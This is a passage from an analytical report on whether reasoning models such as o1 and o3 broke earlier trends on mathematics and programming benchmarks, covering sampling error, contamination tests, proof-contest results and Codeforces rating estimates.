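Scores had risen from 6.9% to PaLM's 8.8% in 13 months, or about 1.8 points a year. At that rate, Minerva was 14 years ahead of the trend, which exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. But Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which scored 19.1%. If davinci-002 is counted as the last model before Minerva, the lead shrinks to about 0.9 years. The 14-year figure, like the one for o3 on ARC-AGI-1, depends on a nearly flat baseline.

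Minerva scored 24.8 percentage points higher than PaLM on MATH, and o1-preview scored 25.2 points higher than GPT-4o. A new kind of training had therefore produced a jump of about this size before, without using reinforcement learning to train long reasoning.

### How far ahead o1 was on MATH

GPT-4 is the last model in the table from before the baseline cutoff of January 2024. Scores rose by 46.0 points in the 2.02 years from the first MATH results to GPT-4, or 22.7 points a year. OpenAI published o1's score 1.50 years later, so its lead was

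D = (94.8 − 52.9) / 22.7 − 1.50 = 0.3 years.

The next table repeats the calculation with other models at the end of the baseline. Every baseline starts with the 6.9% from March 2021.

| Last earlier model | Lead in percentage points | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| GPT-4 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |
| GPT-4o at 60.3% | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| GPT-4o at 76.6% | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

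These baselines all include Minerva's jump, which raises the earlier rate and makes o1 look less unusual. A baseline that starts with Minerva excludes the jump. Measured in percentage points, o1 is exactly on that trend if the baseline ends with GPT-4, and 2.1 years ahead if it ends with GPT-4o (60.3%).

The maximum score of 100% also limits how far ahead of the earlier trend a model can be. If GPT-4 is the last model in that trend, a perfect score in September 2024 would have been only 0.6 years ahead when progress is measured in percentage points.

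Krakauer found that a straight line fitted the record MATH scores up to the end of 2025 better than either of two S-shaped curves. This is some evidence against a sharp break, though the fit used only nine records. He also estimated a rise of 34 points a year across models, but that estimate includes reasoning models, so it can't serve as the rate of progress before them.

### AIME scores under different rules

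OpenAI's AIME scores use several scoring rules, which the table keeps separate. "Tools" here means that the model could run code.

| Model | 2024, one attempt | 2024, vote of 64 | 2024, tools | 2025, one attempt | 2025, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | – | 6.7% | – |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | – | – | – |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | – | – | – |
| o3-mini, high setting | 83.6% | – | 87.3% | – | 86.5% |
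| o3 | – | – | 95.2% | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 94.6% | – |

The vote scores correspond to 4, 17 and 25 correct answers out of 30, so OpenAI apparently combined the two 15-problem papers set each year. GPT-4o's 6.7% comes from *Math Reasoning on AIME25 (Accuracy)* on Wizwand, another site that collects results. The 88.9% for o3 comes from *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article about OpenAI's launch results. The o3-mini scores with tools come from a later OpenAI chart, which marks that model with an unexplained asterisk.

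A majority vote can succeed on problems where most single attempts fail. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 40% of attempts and gives any particular wrong answer in at most 10%. One attempt will probably fail, but the most common answer among 64 attempts will almost always be right. Voting doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer.

On the 2024 papers, o1 averaged 22.3 correct answers out of 30 with one attempt per problem and got 25 with the vote. Its gain over GPT-4o was 65 percentage points when both models had single attempts and 70 when both used votes. Comparing o1's 93% from 1,000 attempts with GPT-4o's single attempts would instead show a gain of 84 points.

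With tools, a model can write a short program to check every possible case, which is particularly useful on AIME because every answer is a whole number below 1,000. On the 2025 papers, running Python code raised o3's score from 88.9% to 98.4%, or from an average of 3.3 mistakes in 30 problems to 0.5. Voting across eight attempts with Python raised the score to 100%. OpenAI warned against comparing scores with tools to scores without them.

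Scores also depend on how much a model reasons. According to OpenAI (2025), o3-mini's low reasoning setting roughly matched the older o1-mini, its medium setting roughly matched o1, and its high setting beat both.

Published lists often mix these rules. CodeSOTA lists o1-preview at 83.3% on AIME 2024, but that is o1's majority-vote score, almost 39 points above o1-preview's single-attempt score. It also lists o3 at 96.7% without naming the version or the scoring rule. That figure is higher than OpenAI's 95.2% for o3 with tools, and may refer to the preview announced in December 2024.

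### Which gains are larger than the sampling error

With only 30 problems, a model's score depends heavily on which problems the organisers happened to set. The approximate standard error of a score p on n problems is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error for o1's 74.4% on 30 problems is √(0.744 × 0.256 / 30), or 8.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 59% to 90%. The same score on a single 15-problem paper would give an interval from 52% to 96%.

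OpenAI averaged its single-attempt scores over many attempts, which removes the luck of individual attempts but not the luck of which problems were on the exam. The formula therefore somewhat overstates the error of these averages. It is also unreliable for scores very close to 100%.

To find the margin of error for the difference between two scores, we square their standard errors, add the squares, take the square root and multiply by 1.96. For o1-preview and o1, the standard errors are 9.1 and 8.0 points, so the margin is 1.96 × √(9.1² + 8.0²), or about 24 points.

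| Comparison | Papers | Gain in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 2024 | 35.3 | ±20.6 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 2024 | 29.8 | ±23.7 |
| o1 to o3-mini, high setting | 2024 | 9.2 | ±20.5 |
| o3 to GPT-5, without tools | 2025 | 5.7 | ±13.8 |
| o3 without tools to o3 with Python | 2025 | 9.5 | ±12.1 |

Only the first two gains exceed their margins. The margins are probably too wide, because both scores in each row are from the same problems, and an unusually hard set would lower both. Even so, the 5.7-point difference between o3 and GPT-5 is fewer than two problems out of 30, which is very weak evidence that GPT-5 is better at mathematics.

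Scores on MATH have much smaller sampling errors. Even if OpenAI used only 500 of its problems, the margin of error for o1's 94.8% is about 2 points either way. Almost all the uncertainty about o1's gain comes from GPT-4o's two conflicting scores.

### Why AIME gives 22 years

The 2024 papers have no scores from before the baseline cutoff, so the conversion to years needs an assumed starting score. Suppose the best model of March 2021 would have scored zero. That is generous to the earlier trend, since a higher starting score would make the rise to GPT-4o's 9.3% slower. The earlier rate is then 9.3 points in 3.19 years, or 2.9 points a year, and o1's lead is

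D = (74.4 − 9.3) / 2.9 − 0.33 = 22 years.

On MATH, the same two dates gave a lead of 1.7 years, using GPT-4o's score of 60.3%. Models had already gained 53 points by May 2024, which left at most 40 for o1 to gain. The maximum score therefore limited the measured lead. On AIME, models had gained only 9 points, which left up to 91 for o1. Near-zero early scores there kept the earlier rate of progress low, which inflated the measured lead.

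The AIME result also depends heavily on GPT-4o's score, which OpenAI's announcement gives as 9.3% in its table of results but 12% in its text. Using 12% reduces o1's lead from 22 years to 16. Starting the baseline with GPT-4 in March 2023, and assuming that it too would have scored zero, reduces the lead to 8 years.

On the logit scale, the gains from GPT-4o to o1 are much closer: 2.5 logits on MATH and 3.3 on AIME. The scale can also give a better estimate of the missing 2021 AIME score. GPT-4o scored 2.7 logits lower on AIME than on MATH. If the gap was the same in 2021, a model with 6.9% on MATH would have scored about 0.5% on AIME. From that starting score, o1 was 3.2 years ahead of the earlier trend on AIME, compared with 2.3 years on MATH. Using CodeSOTA's 76.6% for GPT-4o on MATH reduces these leads to 2.5 years on AIME and 1.1 on MATH.

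These estimates are rough because the gap between the tests varied, and was only 1.8 logits for o1. They are still much more plausible than the estimate of 22 years, which is based on AIME scores continuing to rise by only 2.9 points a year as models improved.

Later scores suggest that the slow rise would have ended even without reasoning models. Wizwand lists a score of 33.3% on AIME 2025 for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and which does not reason at length before answering. That is 27 points above GPT-4o, released 11 months earlier. Reasoning models may have contributed indirectly, for example if OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on their solutions. But a rise that fast is hard to reconcile with an underlying trend of 2.9 points a year.

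### Old and new models under one procedure

GPT-4o's two MATH scores differ by 16 points, about half the measured gap between GPT-4o and o1. Epoch AI's own runs avoid this kind of discrepancy. They use only Level 5, the hardest part of MATH, where scores took longer to reach the ceiling.

In these runs, o1 scored 29 points higher than Phi-4, the best model at the time whose weights anyone could download, according to Epoch AI. On GPQA Diamond, the gap was 20 points. Phi-4 was a small Microsoft model that did not reason at length, so the 29 points reflect differences in size and training data as well as reasoning, and do not measure o1's lead over the previous frontier.

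Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* combines three practice exams written by students in OTIS, an olympiad training programme. Its 45 problems have the same answer format as the real AIME and are harder than MATH Level 5 but easier than FrontierMath. GPT-5 scored 87.2% on its medium reasoning setting, according to AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025). With only 45 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 97%.

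Epoch AI's index combines FrontierMath with easier tests, including MATH Level 5 and the OTIS exams, and with results from MathArena, a separate collection of mathematics tests. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale.

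## Tests with fresh and altered mathematics problems

Contamination is very unlikely to explain most of the 65-point rise from GPT-4o to o1 on the 2024 AIME papers. Those papers are public, so models may have trained on them, and a rise produced that way would not be evidence of a break in mathematical ability. But the gain was slightly larger on the 2025 papers, which did not exist when OpenAI released o1. Contamination probably inflated some of the 2024 scores, which affects the size of the break but not whether there was one.

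### How leaked problems could imitate a break

Suppose two models can each solve 10% of the problems on a test by reasoning. The older model finished training before the test appeared online, so it scores 10%. The newer one has memorised the answers to 60% of the problems and solves 10% of the rest, so it scores 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 64%. The score rises by 54 points with no gain in skill. If the newer model is also the first reasoning model, the new training method appears to have caused the rise.

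Scores on old tests can't show how often contamination has raised them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Models had reached 80% on 27 of them, and Deveci and Ataman considered it generally unknown whether the main reason was better models or contamination.

Researchers have three ways of testing for contamination, each with its own blind spot.

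| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, matched in difficulty to an old set | Memory of the old problems | Heavy practice on the same style of problem |
| Contests held after a model's release | Memory of any published problem | Near-copies of the new problems that were already online |
| Altered versions of known problems | Memory of the exact wording or answer | Memory of a method that still works after the change |

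A lower score on the new problems could also mean that they are harder. The matched design deals with this best, because researchers can check the problems' difficulty before testing any models.

### Matched problems before reasoning models

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one, someone sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages that person writes in a year. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a fresh equivalent, GSM1k, without help from language models. They started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205 after checking the answers and matching the size of the numbers to those in GSM8k.

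Three checks suggested that the new problems were about as hard as the old ones from GSM8k. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models with no GSM8k problems in their training data also did about equally well on both sets.

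The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have a larger gap, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems.

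GSM1k predates o1, so it can only test the baseline set by earlier models. If contamination had inflated those models' scores, earlier progress would look too fast and the reasoning models' lead too small. GSM1k shows little sign of this for the leading models on school arithmetic. The baseline on MATH could still be inflated, because MATH is a different test and different problems leaked into training data.

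### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new competitions soon after the problems came out. Each model attempted every problem four times, and its score is the average. The study also compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams to look for contamination.

A model could do better on the 2024 exam papers than on the 2025 ones just because the 2024 papers were easier. Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for this. They paired the score that earned a person a given rank in 2024 with the score that earned the same rank in 2025, and drew a line through these pairs. If the papers differ only in difficulty, each model's pair of scores should fall close to the line.

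Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 papers than the line predicts. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored about 40 points above it. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a harder student competition organised by Harvard and MIT. Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to HMMT being less well known, and so less likely to end up in training data.

The correction assumes that whatever makes an exam harder for people also makes it harder for models. With only 30 problems a year, the 2024 exams may also have suited language models by chance. That would raise many models' scores together, so the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. It would not explain why QwQ-32B-Preview was so far above the others, and contamination is by far the most likely explanation for that.

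Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found earlier problems similar to eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT 2025 problems. Most of these nine were among the easier problems, and the researchers judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

### How much of the gain remains

The table gives MathArena's scores on the February 2025 contests. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 after those contests, so only the scores in the rows above theirs are certain to be free of direct leaks.

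| Model | Release | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| o1, medium setting | December 2024 | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| o3-mini, high setting | January 2025 | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| o3, high setting | April 2025 | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5, high setting | August 2025 | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Top 1% of human entrants | – | 84.4% | 66.8% |

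o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o on the 2024 papers and 70 points higher on the 2025 papers. The margin of error on the second figure is about 18 points, so the two gains are indistinguishable. o3 scored 86 points higher than GPT-4o on the 2024 papers, where it could run code, and 77.5 points higher on the 2025 papers, where it could not. Its 2025 gain is about 90% of its 2024 gain, and the inability to run code may account for the difference.

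The eight near-copies make little difference to the gain. If o1 solved all eight only because it had seen something similar, and GPT-4o solved none, then o1 would have averaged 16.5 correct answers on the other 22 problems and GPT-4o 3.5. The gain would still be 59 percentage points.

The comparison between years allows for a larger correction. If contamination raised o1's 2024 score by 20 points, the top of the usual range, and left GPT-4o's unchanged, o1's gain over GPT-4o would fall from 65 points to 45, and its lead over the earlier AIME trend would fall from 3.2 years to 2.3 on the logit scale. This assumption is deliberately unfavorable to o1, since GPT-4o may also have seen some of the answers.

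Results were similar on HMMT, which has harder problems. Every model released before September 2024 scored below 10%, and o1 then reached 48.3%. This gain can't be expressed as years of earlier progress, because nobody has comparable HMMT scores for models from 2021 to 2023. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 had surpassed GPT-4o without using long reasoning. o1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 was smaller than its lead over GPT-4o but still very large, at 57 points on AIME and 35 on HMMT.

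### Altered problems

New contests provide only a few dozen problems at a time, but altering old problems can produce any number. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) turned benchmark problems into small programs that insert different numbers each time a model takes the test. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as suggesting substantial contamination on MATH, even among leading models. If so, part of the progress on MATH before o1 also came from memorization, and o1's lead over the true earlier trend may have been larger than it seemed.

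Changing the numbers in a problem exposes a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that has memorised the method. Later benchmarks such as MATH-Perturb (2025) make harder changes to the problems. Balunovic and colleagues prefer new contests because, they argue, altered problems still rely on the same patterns of reasoning as the originals. With harder changes, a model may also fail a problem simply because it is more difficult than the original. An altered test therefore needs human scores or a similar check of difficulty before a drop in a model's score can count as evidence of memorisation.

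### Qwen's memory of MATH problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorization more directly, by showing models only the beginning of a problem. One MATH problem is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the text, which does not mention 2²⁴, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then answered it correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, produced a different question.

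The next table shows how often models that were given the first 60% of each problem reproduced the rest exactly. MATH-500 is a 500-problem selection from MATH, and LiveMathBench is a collection that its makers updated in May 2025.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer problems in LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2%. Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw the first 80% of the text, so some endings are easy to guess. But guessing can't explain the gap between the models or Qwen's drop on the newer problems.

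This matters for research on reinforcement learning, because many published experiments used Qwen2.5 models and tested them on MATH-500. Some reported large gains from very few examples, or even from rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. Wu and colleagues repeated one such experiment, giving each answer a 50% chance of being rewarded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, while Llama improved little or got worse.

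Much of Qwen's apparent gain came from how the test presented the questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model did badly when the questions came in a chat format it had never learned, and much better without it. Reinforcement learning mostly raised its score to the level it could already reach without the format.

Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and exceeded its estimated earlier limit. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. So the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 probably did not come from better reasoning, and similar results from Qwen2.5 need confirmation on clean problems or with other models. The experiment also supports the main claim behind reasoning models, since reinforcement learning with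 correct rewards improved performance on fresh problems.

### Why proof scores were so low in early 2025

Olympiads require full proofs, unlike AIME and MATH. Each of the six problems is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. The next table lists results as percentages of the maximum.

| Contest | Model | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | o3-mini | 2% | Independent experts |
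| USAMO, March 2025 | o1-pro | 3% | Independent experts |
| USAMO, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | Independent experts |
| IMO, July 2025 | GPT-5 | 38% | MathArena's experts |
| IMO, July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | 83% | IMO coordinators |
| IMO, July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 83% | Former medallists |
| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with a scaffold | 86% | Official jury |
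| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% | AI models, then people |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | AI models, then people |
| IMO, July 2026 | Celia; dots-note-3.0 | 100% | IMO organisers |

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release and added several newer models later. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the solutions, with two assigned to each problem. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

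AIME and the USAMO were held a month apart, but o3-mini scored 86.7% on AIME, which requires only answers, and 2% on the USAMO, which requires proofs. Part of this gap comes from difficulty, because people have to do well on exams such as AIME to qualify for the USAMO. However, o3-mini also scored 67.5% on HMMT, which is harder than AIME, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Another possible explanation is training that rewards correct final answers, because a proof, a lucky guess and a pattern that happens to hold all earn the same reward. Petrov and colleagues often saw models check a few small cases and then claim that the result held in general. Checking cases can help find an answer, but it doesn't prove the general result. In other solutions, models dismissed essential steps as trivial, and o3-mini did this especially often.

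The habit of giving one final answer also caused mistakes. In one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number met the condition, but then put only 2 in the box where models are trained to write their answers. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an early exception, scoring about 25%. Petrov and colleagues count it as available before the problems became public, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, puts the best score by any model released before the contest at just under 5%. This disagreement affects how quickly the gap started to close, but not how large it was for the models of late 2024.

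### Gold-medal scores at the IMO

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 out of 42. That was enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won. Google's model worked in ordinary language and within the official 4.5-hour limit, according to The Express Tribune. The year before, Google's specialised systems took two to three days to solve four problems.

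IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, according to a post by its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, that Willison quotes. Dawn reports that IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the result and that graders found most of the proofs easy to follow. But OpenAI did not enter officially, so the IMO could not verify its score, according to Gizmodo. The company relied on former medallists to check its proofs, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*.

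Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. In MathArena's test, GPT-5 came first with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal, and o3 got 7. Even these scores took a lot of extra computation, because each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. A judge who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. The gold-medal results were therefore evidence of what two companies could do privately, several months before similar performance was widely available.

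### How far the gap has closed

By 2026, the best models scored almost as well on contests that require proofs as on those that require only answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT and 98% on the proof-based USAMO. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the month after the USAMO, but the earlier GPT-5.4 had already scored 95%. Weaker models still scored lower on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% on MathArena's answer-only contests, which include some especially hard problems, and 47% on the USAMO.

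People did all the marking in 2025, but in 2026 three AI models graded the solutions first and people then reviewed every one. The combined AI grades were within one percentage point of the final human grades for the three models compared, though individual AI graders sometimes overrated weak proofs by almost 20 points. Official human marking also supports the improvement. The Putnam competition's own jury, which knew that an AI had written the solutions, scored DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale and its scaffold high enough to place among the top three human entrants.

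Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the July 2026 IMO, Huawei with Celia and RedNote with dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits only RedNote, while HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) includes both. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores. The companies received the problems after the human exam and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. An investor also reported perfect scores for four other models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says AI agents had graded those.

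The best AI systems solved four IMO problems in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026. These results are weak evidence of a steady trend, because the 2024 systems were specialised and only one result predates o1. As with FrontierMath, the gains on proofs can't be converted into years of progress because there is no earlier rate to compare them with.

Contest problems also don't test whether a model can detect a false claim, a skill that mathematicians need. MathArena tests this by altering true statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asking for proofs. A model passes if it identifies the error or responds that it can't prove the statement. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 38%, although both had scored at least 95% on the USAMO. Most other models produced a supposed proof in more than 80% of cases.

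## Ratings and medals in programming contests

Programming contests also use new problems, and thousands of people attempt them under the same time limit. The Codeforces rating of o1 was about two years ahead of the trend for earlier general-purpose models, and o3's was nearly five years ahead. But Google DeepMind had already built systems specifically for such contests, and o1 did little or no better than the latest of them. So whether o1 broke the trend depends on whether the baseline should include those systems.

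### What a rating means

Codeforces ratings work much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If contestant A has rating R_A and contestant B has rating R_B, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo system, the expected odds between two contestants depend only on the difference between their ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. GPT-4o is rated 808 and o1-preview 1258, a difference of 450, so o1-preview should finish ahead of GPT-4o in 1 / (1 + 10^(−450/400)) = 93% of contests. A contestant rated 2450 would have the same chance against one rated 2000.

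The rating is a logit scale in different units, with 174 points equal to one logit. This removes the choice between percentage points and logits, a choice that changed the results a lot on other tests. A rating also has no maximum, unlike a percentage score. An unusually hard contest doesn't lower the rating, because it lowers everyone's score and the rating depends on finishing order.

The rating scale can't measure a model that comes first in every contest, because a higher rating would always fit its results better. Ratings from different years may also not be comparable. If the human contestants become more skilled while their average rating stays the same, a rating of 1500 takes more skill than it used to.

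### From AlphaCode to Gemini 3 Deep Think

A specialised system in this table is one that its developer built or tuned for programming contests.

| System | Date | Type | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | Specialised | 1238 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | General | 392 |
| AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | Specialised | About 1600–1900 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | General | 808 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | General, reasoning | 1258 |
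| o1 | September 2024 | General, reasoning | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | September 2024 | Specialised, reasoning | 2214 |
| o3, early checkpoint | December 2024 | General, reasoning | 2724 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | General, reasoning | 3455 |

The ratings from GPT-4o to o3 come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, and GPT-4's comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 comes from *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022), which places it in the top 28% of users who had recently entered a contest. Specialised systems were far ahead of general models at first. AlphaCode was rated 430 points above GPT-4o, which came out more than two years later.

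Google DeepMind did not publish a numerical rating for AlphaCode 2. Its *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that the system beat 85% of contest entrants and places it between Codeforces' "Expert" and "Candidate Master" categories, which meet at a rating of 1900. OpenAI's percentiles imply a lower rating of about 1610, based on linear interpolation between 1258 (62nd percentile) and 1673 (89th percentile). The calculation of years uses both ends of this range because the difference affects the result.

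Percentiles are a poor substitute for ratings because the comparison group changes. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of recently active users in 2022, while o1-preview's slightly higher rating exceeded those of only 62% by OpenAI's count. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that 54.3% of entrants did better than AlphaCode in the ten contests Google DeepMind used to test it.

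### How developers estimated the ratings

All these ratings come from simulations of past contests. The developer runs the model on the old problems, works out where it would have placed among the human contestants, and converts those placements into a rating. The developer also has to make several choices, including how many solutions the model may write, how many it may submit, and how much time to count against it.

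AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million programs for each problem. Google DeepMind ran them on the example test in the problem statement, which eliminated about 95%. The system grouped the remaining 50,000 or so by their outputs on newly generated inputs. A second model then chose the best program from each of the ten largest groups, and the system submitted those ten in order until one passed. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode.

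Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, so Google DeepMind also had to simulate a time penalty. It assumed that AlphaCode 2 worked from the easiest problem to the hardest and finished at the two-hour mark. The first AlphaCode's average position would have improved from the top 54.3% to the top 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalty.

OpenAI's o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, had a rating of 1807 without any selection among its programs. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and OpenAI's full selection strategy raised it to 2214. Selection therefore added 407 points, about three times the 134-point gap between o1-ioi without selection and the ordinary o1.

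OpenAI tested o3 on 12 contests. The model made 1,162 attempts at each problem, a learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of the top ten passed the full set of tests. On one problem, only six attempts were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first.

OpenAI handled time differently from Google DeepMind. It gave o3 the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed submissions. OpenAI meant this to reduce the advantage of a model that can work on every problem at once. Scoring o3 by its real thinking time on a very large computer cluster would have produced a higher rating.

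AlphaCode's rating of 1238 and o3's rating of 2724 were measured under different conditions. Both systems had ten submissions per problem, but AlphaCode chose them from up to a million programs and o3 from about a thousand. The contests, opponents and treatment of time also differed. These differences could plausibly shift the gap by a few hundred points, but they could hardly account for all 1,486.

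Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives the highest rating in the table, 3455. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes another method. The company tested the model on 222 problems from contests between April and October 2025, left out the easiest problems and allowed one attempt at each, a stricter limit than OpenAI's ten. But the problems had been public for at least three months, and the evaluation does not give a cutoff date for the training data.

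### Years of progress from two baselines

The general baseline runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The rating rose by 416 points in 1.17 years, or 357 a year. OpenAI published o1's rating four months after GPT-4o's release, so its lead was

D = (1673 − 808) / 357 − 0.33 = 2.1 years.

The specialised baseline runs from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2, which came out 1.84 years later. It rises by 197 points a year if AlphaCode 2's rating was 1600, or by 360 if it was 1900. The table shows how many years each later system was ahead of the three possible trends, with negative numbers for systems that were behind.

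| System | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2, at 1600 | AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2, at 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| o1-ioi | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| o3, early checkpoint | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 5.7 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

o1's two-year lead disappears when measured against the specialised baseline. The fairest comparison for AlphaCode 2 is o1-ioi, since both combine a tuned model with heavy sampling and selection, and o1-ioi was between zero and 2.4 years ahead of the trend. The o3 result depends on AlphaCode 2's rating, which is uncertain. At a rating of 1900, o3's lead falls from 4.8 years to 1.2, but at 1600 it barely changes, because the slower rate of improvement offsets the higher starting point.

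The specialised baseline is the correct one under the definition of a frontier series, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o never held the record on Codeforces and both AlphaCode systems predate the January 2024 cutoff. But Google DeepMind considered AlphaCode 2 too expensive to run at scale, so its rating did not reflect what people could use. Readers interested in publicly available models therefore have good reason to prefer the general baseline, against which the break is large.

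GPT-4's baseline rating is imprecise because the model failed most of the problems. The evidence that o1 and o3 are ahead is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how far ahead they are. If GPT-4's true rating were 600, o1 would be 4.5 years ahead and o3 10 years ahead. If it were 200, the leads would be 1.3 and 3.1 years.

The later ratings also give some evidence of a slope change. Between o3 and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the record rose by about 640 points a year, faster than any of the three earlier rates, and the lead over the old trend grew in every column. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single comparison between two companies that measured their ratings differently.

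### Hard problems in mid-2025

A model can have a high rating and still fail to solve the hardest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), produced with help from olympiad medallists, tested models on recent contest problems. With a single attempt and no tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, roughly those rated above 3000 on Codeforces.

OpenAI's results for individual problems are consistent with this, although it seems to conflict with o3's place among the top 200 active contestants. The 12 contests included 24 problems rated 3000 or higher, and o3 solved three of them with its ranked attempts. About 1.2% of its individual attempts at those 24 problems were correct, so with one attempt at each it would most likely have solved none. Its high rating came mainly from solving almost all the easier problems, which most human contestants do not manage.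 OpenAI acknowledged that the best people still solved more than 85% of problems and remained much stronger than o3.

Later systems did solve very hard new problems, though in live contests and with far more computation than one attempt per problem.

### The International Olympiad in Informatics

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the main programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, spread over two days. Each problem is divided into subtasks, and contestants keep their best result on each one, so an extra submission cannot lower their score.

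| Contest | System | Submissions per problem | Score | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-ioi | 50 | 213 | About 360 |
| 2024 | o1-ioi, relaxed limit | 10,000 | 362 | About 360 |
| 2024 | o3, tested afterwards | 50 | 396 | About 360 |
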